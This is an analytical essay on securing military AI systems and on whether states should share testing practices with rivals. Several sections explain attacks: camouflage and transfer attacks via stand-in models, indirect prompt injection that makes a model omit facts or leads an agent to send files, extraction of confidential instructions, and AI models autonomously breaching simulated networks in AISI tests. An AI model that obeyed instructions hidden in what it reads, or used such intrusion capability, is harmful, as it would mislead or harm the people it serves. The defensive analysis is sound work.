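Someone who steals a model's weights can run it on their own computers and search for weaknesses undetected for months. The basic defence is access control, which limits access to the weights file to a few people and records each time they use it. Hardware isolation adds further protection by decrypting the weights in an area of the processor that other programs cannot read. Both measures slow maintenance, because engineers investigating a failure also need to see inside the model.

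Small drones are especially hard to protect because armies expect to lose some of them. An enemy who recovers one can study its hardware in a laboratory for as long as they like. The army could make the drone erase its keys when it loses contact with its base, but then an enemy might be able to disable it by jamming its radio. It may be safer to install only the model needed for each mission and assume that the enemy will eventually obtain it.

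Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't stop every attack. An attacker can build a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the real one. This often works because models trained for similar tasks tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. An attacker can also query the real model and study its answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Limiting queries helps protect a model on a network, but it also delays legitimate heavy users.

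The model may also leak its training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set. If the record is a photograph of a secret vehicle, a positive answer could reveal that somebody had photographed it. Differential privacy, a training technique that limits how much any one example can affect the model, reduces this leak but may also reduce accuracy.

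### Deceptive inputs

An opponent can attack an AI system by changing its input without tampering with the model, which researchers call evasion. Netting that hides a tank from a drone is one example. Much of the research uses tiny, carefully computed changes to an image, but real attackers often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial system that detects fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the system had marked uncertain, the researchers found 100 deliberate evasions, and the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. An army that tests only against sophisticated mathematical attacks could miss equally simple methods, such as covering a vehicle with a tarpaulin.

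Three families of defence have held up reasonably well:

| Defence | How it works | Cost and limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Developers generate deceptive examples and train the model to answer them correctly | Training is expensive, and accuracy on ordinary images usually falls |
| Randomized smoothing | The system adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer | The guarantee covers only some inputs and only small changes |
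| Formal verification | Engineers prove mathematically that no change within a set limit alters the answer | The calculations become too heavy for large networks |

The guarantees in the last two rows cover only small changes, such as a slight shift in the brightness of many pixels. A net over a tank changes much of the picture, so even a correct proof that the model tolerates slight noise is nearly irrelevant to this threat. The army must rely instead on training the model on realistic disguises and testing it in the field.

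The drone can also check its inputs for signs of an attack. It can compare images from its colour camera with those from a thermal one, and raise an alarm if a warm engine appears where the model detects only bushes. The second camera adds weight and uses power, and the alarms can become a nuisance. If the check wrongly flags one frame in 1,000 and runs on ten frames a second, the operator will get about 36 false alarms an hour.

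The army also has to decide what the drone does after an alarm. In a fallback mode, it might stop drawing boxes and pass the raw video to the operator, or fly home. This prevents a deceived model from misleading the crew, but an enemy who learns what triggers the fallback can send every drone home without having to hide its tanks.

### Instructions hidden in what a language model reads

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. Suppose an intelligence officer asks a model to summarise captured documents, and one of them tells the reader not to mention a certain bridge. The model may treat that sentence as part of its instructions. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never uses the system and only controls something it will read. Military intelligence seems especially exposed, since the enemy wrote much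 of what the model reads.

An agent can do more harm than a summary that leaves something out. Hidden text might lead it to send a file or change a supply order, depending on the tools it can use. A person with direct access could also try to extract confidential information from the system. Vassilev and colleagues report that, for some combinations of model and dataset, a few fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the confidential instructions that developers had given the model.

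Filters can remove suspicious sentences, but they can't catch every wording of an instruction, and a strict filter will delete genuine orders in captured documents that the officer needs to read. It is safer to limit what the agent is allowed to do, whatever it reads. An agent that handles enemy documents could have no network access and need approval before it acts. Approving requests takes an officer's time, and an officer who has approved 200 harmless ones may not read the next one carefully. These measures don't restore the missing bridge to the summary, so somebody still has to compare important summaries with the originals.

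### Intrusion into the host computers, and AI that does it

An intruder who controls the drone's ground station can delete the boxes before the operator sees them, without having to fool the model. The defences are the same as for any computer network. Administrators limit accounts, separate the network into parts, install updates and watch for unusual activity, all of which costs money and makes work less convenient. The scarcity of skilled attackers once gave many poorly defended networks some protection in practice, but AI models are now eroding it.

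The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tested whether models can take over simulated networks without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network called The Last Ones. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports better results from a newer version of the same model. This version also solved Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

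Neither network had active defenders. AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with much stronger controls and no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. The Zero Energy run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

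| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

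Twelve successes in 12 runs support a true success rate of at least 78% on that network, at 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic used for the drone's trials. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, an attacker could try many networks.

AISI reported several limits to its tests. It had switched off the safeguards that public versions of the models carry. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no staff or AI responding to the intrusion, and one standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, though it did not give them any passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter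 Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warning that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. They also do not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

AISI did not test a military network, which could be easier or harder to attack. Many military networks have defences that Zero Energy lacked, including separation from the internet and people watching for intruders. But many also run old software on equipment that stays in service for decades. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to take offline any old system they cannot patch or monitor, but an air force can hardly take an aircraft it needs offline. AI can also find flaws for defenders, but this helps an army only if it can install fixes about as fast as its models find the flaws.

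### Why a patch for a model is less certain

Engineers who patch the ground station's software can usually explain why the patch should work, even if it later proves incomplete. They can rarely explain why a fix to a model should work, because no particular line of code is at fault.

Suppose the army learns about the netting. It adds several hundred correctly labelled pictures of netted tanks to the training set and retrains the model, which now detects them. This corrects the model's answers to those examples, but the army doesn't know what made the model fail. A net with a wider mesh or another colour may still hide a tank from the model. Testers could try 50 more nets, but the enemy could then make one they hadn't tried.

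Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences against deceptive inputs. Vassilev and colleagues recount how Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such inputs, and how Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 other defences. Tramèr's team tailored its attacks to each defence and recommended that anyone proposing a new defence do the same. An army should therefore give its red team full knowledge of a repair before trusting it. If the repair fails only against testers who know how it works, its protection depends on secrecy.

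Engineers can try to remove a backdoor by deleting parts of the network or retraining it on clean data, but they can confirm that the backdoor is gone only if they know its trigger. Replacing a model may not remove a weakness to deceptive inputs, because the same inputs often work against the replacement.

The retrained model also needs new field trials, during which the army can change how it uses the drone. It can tell crews not to rely on the boxes in wooded areas, or require a check with a second sensor before anyone treats a field as empty. These measures make the drone less useful, but their effects are easier to predict than those of new weights.

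### SABER: testing the attacks on real vehicles

An army is therefore unsure which attacks to spend the most money defending against. Laboratory researchers control the light, distance and camera angle, while an enemy has to fool a moving vehicle through dust. DARPA acknowledges that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". It set up a programme called SABER to build a red team that can attack such systems under realistic conditions. DARPA reports that Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, is particularly interested in what an enemy could achieve by combining several methods.

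DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes the test systems as a ground vehicle with colour cameras and laser ranging and an uncrewed aircraft with colour and thermal cameras. The red team must consider effects on several sensors, so an attack that deceives only the colour camera may not be enough. The team can include specialists in computer intrusion and physical deception. DARPA also plans to give the attackers different amounts of information about the systems and examine how much difference this makes. The results could help a state judge what it can safely reveal about its own systems.

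AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes SABER as four months of planning followed by nine months with four exercises. The exercises, which include repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles, are meant to set baseline measurements for both attackers and defenders. No field results from SABER appear to be public, so claims about whether a painted pattern would defeat a fielded drone rest mainly on laboratory work and judgement.

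### What US law requires

Congress addressed the security of military AI in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop a cybersecurity policy for the department's AI systems. It also required a report on threats and protective measures by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The policy must address risks at several stages of a system's life. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* lists counterfeit parts, data poisoning, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) and unauthorized access among them.

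Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of security requirements for the AI it buys, weigh their costs against their benefits, and work with companies and universities (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework covers physical security as well as cybersecurity. The department must then write it into its contracting rules, as *CMMC for AI?* (Ferraro, Growley and colleagues, 2026) explains. This could matter more than the internal policy, because a supplier may lose work for breaching a contract but loses little by ignoring a guideline.

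Section 1515 gives the department a year to add AI threats to the cybersecurity training of its military and civilian staff, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025). This is a modest measure, but the effect of hidden instructions and false alarms depends partly on whether the person using the system knows about them.

Hegseth's AI strategy, which came three weeks after the act, has a board that can waive any requirement not in statute. The board cannot waive the duties to write a security policy and a procurement framework, because those are in statute. It is less clear whether the board could waive the detailed rules that the department writes to fulfil those duties, and those rules would provide most of the protection.

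A House Armed Services Committee text for the fiscal 2027 act includes both a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, two aims that can conflict. The reporting programme would fill a gap, because if a brigade discovers that a net hides tanks from its drones, it needs a way to warn every other brigade flying the same model.

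## Why would a state help a rival make its military AI dependable?

American analysts and officials have considered warning rivals about flaws in weapons such as drones, because a rival's unreliable weapons can hurt people on both sides of a border. The reasons to warn a rival are much less obvious than a brigade's reasons to warn other brigades in its own army, since the rival may one day use its drones against the tanks of the state that helped it.

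### How a rival's failures reach other states

A rival might arm its version of the reconnaissance drone and send it to patrol a disputed border, with permission to fire if attacked. If low evening sun then confused the model and the drone fired on soldiers across the border, their government would have a few hours to decide whether the rival had ordered the attack. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe this difficulty in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Governments already face it because human troops sometimes act without orders, but an autonomous system may also fire without anyone intending it to.

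Horowitz and Scharre also expect machines to be worse than soldiers at keeping such incidents small. A human patrol can act on guidance like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can ignore an instruction that no longer makes sense. A machine keeps following its programming, and if it has lost its radio link, nobody can call it back, so it could keep fighting after both governments have agreed to stop. Human soldiers did this in the War of 1812, when they fought the Battle of New Orleans after the peace treaty was signed because the news had not yet reached them.

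Better testing would prevent some of these accidents. A tester who had flown the drone at dusk might well have found its problem with low sun. Testing helps less when a drone works exactly as designed in a situation its designers never imagined. Horowitz and Scharre suggest handling such cases with rules of the road for autonomous systems, modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, and with a direct channel through which one military can ask another what its drone is doing. These measures make a drone's behaviour easier to interpret without making the drone a better weapon. A government that worries mainly about misreading should probably try them before it offers testing advice.

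A rival's weak security is also dangerous, because whoever takes control of an armed drone can point it at anyone, including the state that could have helped secure it. The victims may then blame the rival, whose markings the drone carries. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, the US National Security Commission on AI recommended that the Departments of Defense and Energy fund research on features that would stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming sophisticated autonomous weapons. It added that the United States could share these methods with Russia and China "if appropriate", to keep such weapons from spreading or getting out of control.

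The other worry is that a government that suspects its rival of skipping tests may skip some of its own, and that the rival may then do the same. Horowitz and Scharre call this a "race to the bottom" on safety. They think this term is more accurate than "arms race" because military spending on AI was still modest when they wrote. They suggest that competitive pressure may have rushed poison gas into use in the First World War. In the Second, Germany diverted money from proven technologies to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. More recently, Hegseth's AI strategy openly ranked slowness as a greater risk than haste.

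Horowitz and Scharre offer several ideas to examine for easing the pressure, without advocating any of them outright. Governments could publicly stress the importance of testing, publish their testing process, agree on common standards and share civilian research on AI safety. Publishing the process would resemble American practice on legal reviews of weapons, which the United States urges other states to carry out while keeping its own reviews private.

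It is unclear whether sharing testing practices would reassure a rival. A testing manual doesn't prove that the army that wrote it follows it, and Horowitz and Scharre themselves think public statements carry more weight alongside large investments in testing. A Russian or Chinese planner who read the American manuals in 2026 would also have read about the cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office.

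### A better-tested weapon is a better weapon

Horowitz and Scharre warn in the same paper that a successful exchange about testing would make the rival's AI systems work better in war, which is the main objection to sharing. A government therefore has to judge whether a rival with effective AI is more dangerous to it than one with accident-prone AI. To limit how much the rival gains, Horowitz and Scharre recommend sharing only high-level information about how the testing bureaucracy works. That would help, but if the information is too general to improve the rival's weapons, it may also be too general to prevent accidents with them.

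Another argument, addressed to impatient officers, is that rigorous testing is worth the delay because it produces superior weapons. This seems right, but it is also the best reason not to teach a rival how to test, since the rival's weapons would improve too.

NSCAI raised the same doubt in an endnote to its recommendation. Its precedent was the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon without making the weapon more powerful. The commission was not sure that any AI technology could similarly reduce the risk of unauthorized or accidental escalation without also making the system perform significantly better. It concluded that the government would have to consider each technology separately.

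Another of the commission's proposals is fairly similar to a lock. It suggests that the United States, Russia and China agree to build in "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop a system from escalating a conflict in specified scenarios until a human intervened. A tripwire that forbids a drone to return fire near a border doesn't make the drone better at finding tanks. But it does take away some of the owner's freedom of action, which is a reason to expect less enthusiasm for tripwires than for better detectors.

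A state risks losing more when it shares security practices than when it shares reliability practices. An intelligence agency with a way into a rival's drone network can watch the drones' video, learn where they patrol, and perhaps ground them on the first day of a war. It may lose all of this if its government teaches the rival to control access and check its software for tampering. A rival's unreliability is much less useful to an opponent than a way in, which an intruder can use at a time of its choosing, because nobody can choose the day on which a drone will mistake a tractor for a tank.

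A safer system may also encourage bolder behaviour. A general who distrusts an armed drone keeps it away from the border, but may send it there every day after seeing it complete 3,000 trials without a failure. Horowitz and Scharre expect AI to change how much risk leaders will accept, though they don't predict whether leaders will accept more or less. Leaders might take more risks because fewer of their own people are in danger or because they believe the weapons are precise. They might take fewer risks if they come to see AI as uniquely dangerous.

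Finally, a government that helps test a weapon may appear to approve of it, which would be especially awkward if that government were campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons. It would be less awkward for the United States, since NSCAI opposed such a ban. This objection is weaker than the others, because a government can say publicly that it dislikes a weapon but dislikes accidents with it even more. The same dilemma came up over nuclear locks, which made a weapon safer but also let its owner handle it with more confidence.

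### An invented calculation

This example assigns invented numbers to some of these considerations. Each number measures harm or benefit to the state deciding whether to share.

Let the rival's armed drones have a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that costs the sharing state 1,000 units. The state knows a reliability practice, such as a method for choosing test conditions, that would halve the chance to 1%. The practice would also make the rival's drones more effective, which would cost the state 6 units a year. In general, sharing pays when

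(reduction in yearly chance) × (cost of the accident) > (yearly cost of sharing)

Here the left side is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 units. The state gains 10 units and loses 6, for a net gain of 4, so it should share.

The state also knows a security practice, such as stricter control over who may change the drones' software. Sharing it would help keep out stray malware and careless alterations, but this would lower the yearly chance of an accident by only 0.3 percentage points, which is worth 3 units. Sharing it would also close the state's secret way into the drones, which is worth 8 units a year. The state would end up 5 units worse off, so it should keep the practice to itself.

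The two answers differ partly because most accidents in this example don't involve intruders, and partly because the access that could be lost is so valuable. Neither condition need hold in other cases.

The risk of hijacking by outsiders can reverse the second answer. Suppose the 0.3 points leave out terrorists and other third parties, and there is a further 0.6% chance each year that one of them will seize a drone and do 1,000 units of harm. If the practice also prevents this, its benefit rises from 3 units to 9, which is more than the access is worth. An added risk of 0.5% a year would be enough to break even. This may explain why a commission so wary of Russia and China considered sharing a security feature, since it was thinking about terrorists and loss of control. But a feature that keeps out terrorists would normally keep out American cyber units too.

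This kind of hijacking also seems more plausible now that AI models can cheaply break into AISI's hardened test network. A government can no longer assume that only another major power could follow its agents into a rival's system, though those tests don't show how likely a hijacking is.

The access may also be worth less than 8 units, because the rival might replace the software before the state needs to use it. If the chance that the access will still work is only one in three, it is worth about 2.7 units, slightly less than the harm from accidents that the practice would prevent. The case for sharing is also stronger if an accident would do more harm. If that harm were 3,000 units, perhaps because the drones operate close to nuclear forces, reducing the probability of an accident by even 0.3 points would be worth 9 units, more than the full 8 for the access.

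The first answer is also fragile, because the reliability practice halves the yearly chance of an accident only if the rival keeps using its drones as much as before. If the rival trusts them more and flies them 50% more often, the chance falls to 1.5% instead of 1%. The benefit is then 5 units, less than the cost of 6. The cost exceeds the benefit whenever flying increases by more than 40%, even if the extra flights do the sharing state no other harm.

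| Case (all figures invented) | Gain | Loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability practice | 10 | 6 | Share |
| Reliability practice, and the rival flies 50% more | 5 | 6 | Withhold |
| Security practice | 3 | 8 | Withhold |
| Security practice that also stops hijacking by outsiders | 9 | 8 | Share |
| Security practice, when the secret access has a one in three chance of working | 3 | 2.7 | Share |
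| Security practice, when an accident costs 3,000 units | 9 | 8 | Share |

In this model, the sooner a rival would work out a practice for itself, the shorter the time in which the state gains or loses from sharing it. Both periods shrink equally, so the net effect is smaller, but whether sharing helps or harms the state doesn't change. It matters more whether the rival would ever use the practice. If it wouldn't, the state gains nothing by sharing and still shows the rival something about how the state works.

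No government knows the real values. An observer would need 299 accident-free years to show at 95% confidence that a yearly accident rate is below 1%, by the same arithmetic as for the drone's trials. Governments therefore have to rely on judgement and near misses, which makes the record of near misses important.

### How good is the record?

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a recent case in which no weapon malfunctioned. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the intelligence more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified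 the cargo.

According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had given the chatbot details from the ship's manifest and other public information, along with classified signals intelligence. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format probably made the error harder for readers to catch. CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

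The evidence for this account is thin. It comes only from CNN, which relied on four unnamed people. The Pentagon and the regional command that supplied the original intelligence did not reply to CNN. The reporters could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product or, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, what the ship was really carrying. The many later articles are retellings, and even NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026), published the following month, relies on CNN alone. The story is detailed and quite plausible, but it would be unwise to base a policy on it without official confirmation.

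If the account is accurate, it supports part of the case for sharing, because an AI error brought one major power close to using force against another's ship, and did so faster than the usual checks could work. But the error was on the American side and Americans caught it, whereas Horowitz and Scharre's argument concerns a government mistaking a rival's malfunction for an attack. "Almost started a war" is one person's opinion. A boarding would have been a serious incident, but China might have responded with a protest.

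In the deadliest case from the same war, a US cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the school was on an AI-generated target list, but that it is unclear whether AI played a role in the strike. US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Investigators found that someone had missed an analyst's note and that separate computer systems did not exchange information, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A better-tested model might have made no difference if nobody gave it the note. The two countries were already at war, so the strike also reveals little about how an accident might start one.

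Older evidence is mostly indirect. Horowitz and Scharre mention escalatory incidents involving drones in the East China Sea, the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz, but a drone can cause an incident without any fault in its software. They also cite past false alarms from early-warning systems that did not use AI. These cases make it reasonable to fear an accident like the one on the imaginary border, but none is a documented example, and they can't show whether its yearly chance is closer to 2% or to 0.02%. Armed forces have good reasons to keep such accidents secret, so a short public list is weak evidence that they are rare.

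The case of the Chinese ship also casts doubt on how much sharing could achieve. China, the rival in this case, had a strong interest in better American checks, but it is hard to see what Chinese testers could usefully have taught the Pentagon, which already publishes advice on measuring whether people trust AI too much. The command either had no rule requiring the analyst to apply this knowledge or did not enforce one. US officials told CNN that the government has no single set of standards for verifying what these tools produce, and some said that the technology was putting analysts under pressure to work faster.

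In 2021 NSCAI was confident that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and reliable autonomous weapons, and found little evidence that Russia or China had anything as rigorous. That judgement covered weapons, so flaws in a chatbot used by analysts would not disprove it. The commission also noted that Russian and Chinese procedures are secret, if they exist, and that Russia had sent poorly performing ground robots into combat in Syria. An outsider can't easily tell whether the Russian army did not know how to test the robots or did not want to wait for the results. Testing advice would help in the first case, but the army would probably ignore it in the second.

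## What can assurance information give away?

An army that won't wait for test results will probably ignore a rival's advice on testing, but it can still study that advice for clues about the rival's systems. The reconnaissance drone's assurance file contains scores, test images, pass marks and repair records. An opponent could learn from a few pages how to hide a tank from the drone.

### One line in a table of results

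Suppose the army tests the drone against several kinds of cover and finds that it detects 95% of vehicles in the open but only 30% under one particular cover. Out of 40 enemy vehicles, the drone would find about 38 in the open, but only about 12 if they were all under that cover. An opposing army that saw the results table would know which cover to buy, even if it knew nothing about the model.

It may own a dozen kinds of cover that hide a tank from human eyes, but without the table it would have to guess which of them also hides one from this model. The figure doesn't have to be precise to be useful. If the 30% came from only 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 54%. Even at 54%, the drone would find only about 22 of the 40 vehicles, so the cover would still be worth buying.

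The army could instead say, "We test under concealment and set a minimum detection rate beforehand." A partner can apply that practice to its own drones. An opponent learns that the army has thought about concealment, which it would have assumed anyway. It doesn't learn which cover works, how well, or whether the drone passed. Publishing the minimum would reveal more. If it were 25%, the opponent would know that the army is willing to field a drone that misses three out of four covered vehicles.

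Stanley-Lockman (2021) explains in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* that a score holds only for the conditions of the test. A partner therefore also needs to know the light, weather, height and terrain in which the drone was tested. Those conditions outline its operating envelope. If the table covers noon, dusk and haze but not rain, an opponent may also reasonably suspect that the drone does badly in rain or has not been tested in it.

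### What test images and pass marks reveal

A labelled photograph reveals the camera's resolution and whether it records heat as well as visible light. The size of the smallest labelled vehicles in the pictures suggests how far away the drone can recognise a vehicle. The labels also show which vehicles the army expects to meet and how finely it distinguishes between them. The most damaging pictures may be those of the opponent's own equipment. For example, an opponent that sees a photograph of its new troop carrier taken through an open hangar door learns that somebody has been near the hangar.

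Allies also worry about what assurance information can give away. Stanley-Lockman favours much closer cooperation on testing between the United States and its partners, but lists the sensitivity of data exchanges among the obstacles.

Specific test criteria can reveal what a system is for, even though they contain no images or scores. A requirement to find vehicles in birch forest under deep snow suggests where the army expects to fight. If the pass mark is much higher for mobile missile launchers than for lorries, an opponent can guess which the army plans to attack first. A general rule about how rigorously to test systems doesn't reveal this kind of information.

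The US government keeps some of its criteria secret. In June 2026 the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* required several agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and can share their assessments with developers where appropriate. The order concerns commercial models rather than weapons, and gives no reason for the secrecy. One plausible reason is that a public list of tests would show which kinds of intrusion worry the National Security Agency most.

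### Stand-in models, and why attacks transfer

An opponent who can't access the drone's model can develop attacks using a stand-in model, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) calls a surrogate, without sending anything to the real one, called the target. An attack transfers if an input made to fool the surrogate also fools the target. This suits an army that will encounter the enemy's drone only in battle and can't test images on it first.

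Attacks can transfer between separately trained models, even though their weights differ, because models that learn to tell tanks from tractors in similar photographs tend to pick up similar clues. Some of these clues are sensible, such as a turret. Others are faint patterns that happen to go with the right label in the training data, and disturbing them can mislead every model that relies on them. Researchers have also attributed transfer to flaws in the boundaries that models learn between classes and to the geometry of inputs with very many dimensions.

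Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, add an explanation based on how models store what they have learned. A model represents each feature, such as "has tracks", as a direction among its internal numbers. It often needs more features than it has dimensions. One common image classifier, for example, distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 internal numbers. The directions therefore have to overlap, an arrangement called superposition. When the model reads how strongly feature j is present, it gets

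reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every other feature i

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and vⱼ · vᵢ measures how much two directions overlap. The first term is the correct reading and the rest is interference. In an ordinary picture few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can look for an input that activates many features slightly, so that their interference adds up. If ten features each have a strength of 0.2 and an overlap of 0.3 with "tractor", they raise the "tractor" reading by 0.6, though each is too weak to attract attention.

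Models that learn from similar data arrange their features in similar ways, so the same disturbance can mislead several of them. Stevinson and colleagues tested this on an artificial task, using tiny networks whose feature arrangements they could control. As the arrangements converged, the share of disturbances that transferred from one network to another rose from 5% to 98%. The researchers found signs of the same mechanism in more realistic image classifiers, but the 98% figure comes from the tiny networks. They present superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as sufficient to cause this vulnerability, but not as its only cause.

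If this is right, a state that describes its training data helps an opponent build a stand-in with the same weaknesses. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how much such details help. They trained 60 detectors of deepfakes, which are images of people made or altered with AI. The detectors differed in architecture (the design of the network), pretraining (the general training before the specific task) and the data for the final task. They used two methods to prepare attacks on each detector and tried those attacks on the other 59. The table shows how many percentage points each shared detail added to the success rate.

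| What the stand-in shares with the target | First attack method | Second attack method |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22 | 13 |
| Type of pretraining | 9 | 21 |
| Data for the final task | 3 | 19 |
| Only the broad family of architecture | 4 | 7 |

The detail that helps an attacker most depends on the attack, so an owner can't protect a model by hiding just one. Some of these details could easily appear in routine paperwork. A supplier might mention in a brochure which public model it built the drone's detector from, and that would reveal both the architecture and the pretraining.

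Keeping the details secret offers less protection than this might suggest. Attacks from an average stand-in succeeded only 7% of the time with one method and 20% with the other. But Mamede and colleagues also counted how often at least one attack from a whole collection of stand-ins succeeded, and this averaged 64%, even after they excluded every stand-in with the target's exact architecture or its complete set of faked training images. The 64% is an upper bound, because a real attacker wouldn't know in advance which attack would work on which image. The researchers conclude that hiding the details of a model and its data does not show that the model is robust.

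Their attacks made tiny changes to the pixels of digital images, which an army can't do to a tank. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tests a situation closer to the drone's. Camouflage designed to fool some vehicle detectors lowered a standard detection score by at least 47.1% on others. Those scores come from edited images, but the patterns also reduced detection in a small trial that projected them onto model vehicles.

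A study of driving systems, *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), reports much weaker transfer. Its camouflage was meant to shift the position that a detector assigns to a vehicle, and on a different detector the final shift was 13 centimetres at most. Attacks that hide a vehicle may transfer more easily than attacks that shift its apparent position, but two studies with such different aims aren't enough to establish this, and neither tested a military drone.

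A state might also hesitate to say whether it has defended a model against attack. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) estimated how much revealing this fact hurts the model's owner, using nine attacks and 181 image models. It compared a game in which the owner keeps its choice secret with one in which the owner announces it before the attacker picks a stand-in model. The announcement raised the expected error rate in 11 of 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points. In one of these cases, the rate was 36.07% with secrecy and 36.41% after the announcement.

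These losses are small, partly because the attacker in these games would usually have assumed the model was defended anyway. The attacker gained much more by using a stand-in that was itself defended. Against defended models in one set of images, the best attack from an undefended stand-in added 4.61 points to the error rate, while the best attack from a defended stand-in added 17.19 points. Publishing the sentence "we train our models to resist deception" therefore seems fairly safe, but publishing enough detail for someone to reproduce the training is much riskier.

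### Fixes and testing techniques

Suppose the army retrains its drone on pictures of vehicles under the troublesome cover, and advises its allies to do the same. Anyone else who reads the advice learns that detectors without this training probably miss vehicles under that cover. If new field trials take a month and the army then updates 50 of its 500 drones a week, half the fleet will still be running the old detector about nine weeks after retraining began.

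The army could wait until it has updated every drone before it tells anyone, but its allies would remain exposed without knowing it. An attack that works on one model can work on others, so the advice may also reveal weaknesses in drones the army has never seen, especially if their makers started from the same public model.

Testing techniques can also be used to make AI systems more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) discusses this risk for AI safety research in general rather than for weapons. Testers often look for the best performance they can get from a model, so that they don't underestimate it. One technique, telling a language model to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their models. A rival who learned such a technique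 from a shared testing manual could use it to improve its own systems.

Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a developer can use a numerical test of a dangerous capability as a target for improving it. Sharing test data for the drone carries the same risk. A rival with 20 candidate detectors and no pictures of snow can't tell which one works best in winter. If the army shares its labelled snow images, the rival can find out in an afternoon, without learning anything about the army's own drone.

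### Risks to the state that receives help

The receiving state also has reasons to be careful. A simulator that adds fog and snow to images could contain a backdoor that sends copies of those images to the donor. The donor might also have altered the simulator so that a detector with a particular weakness still passes testing. Donated training images could also have been altered to corrupt models trained on them.

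Joint testing can give away more, since visiting testers may need privileged access to the models and the computers that run them. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a collaborator could compromise both. They expect writing a shared set of test questions, which doesn't require that access, to be less risky.

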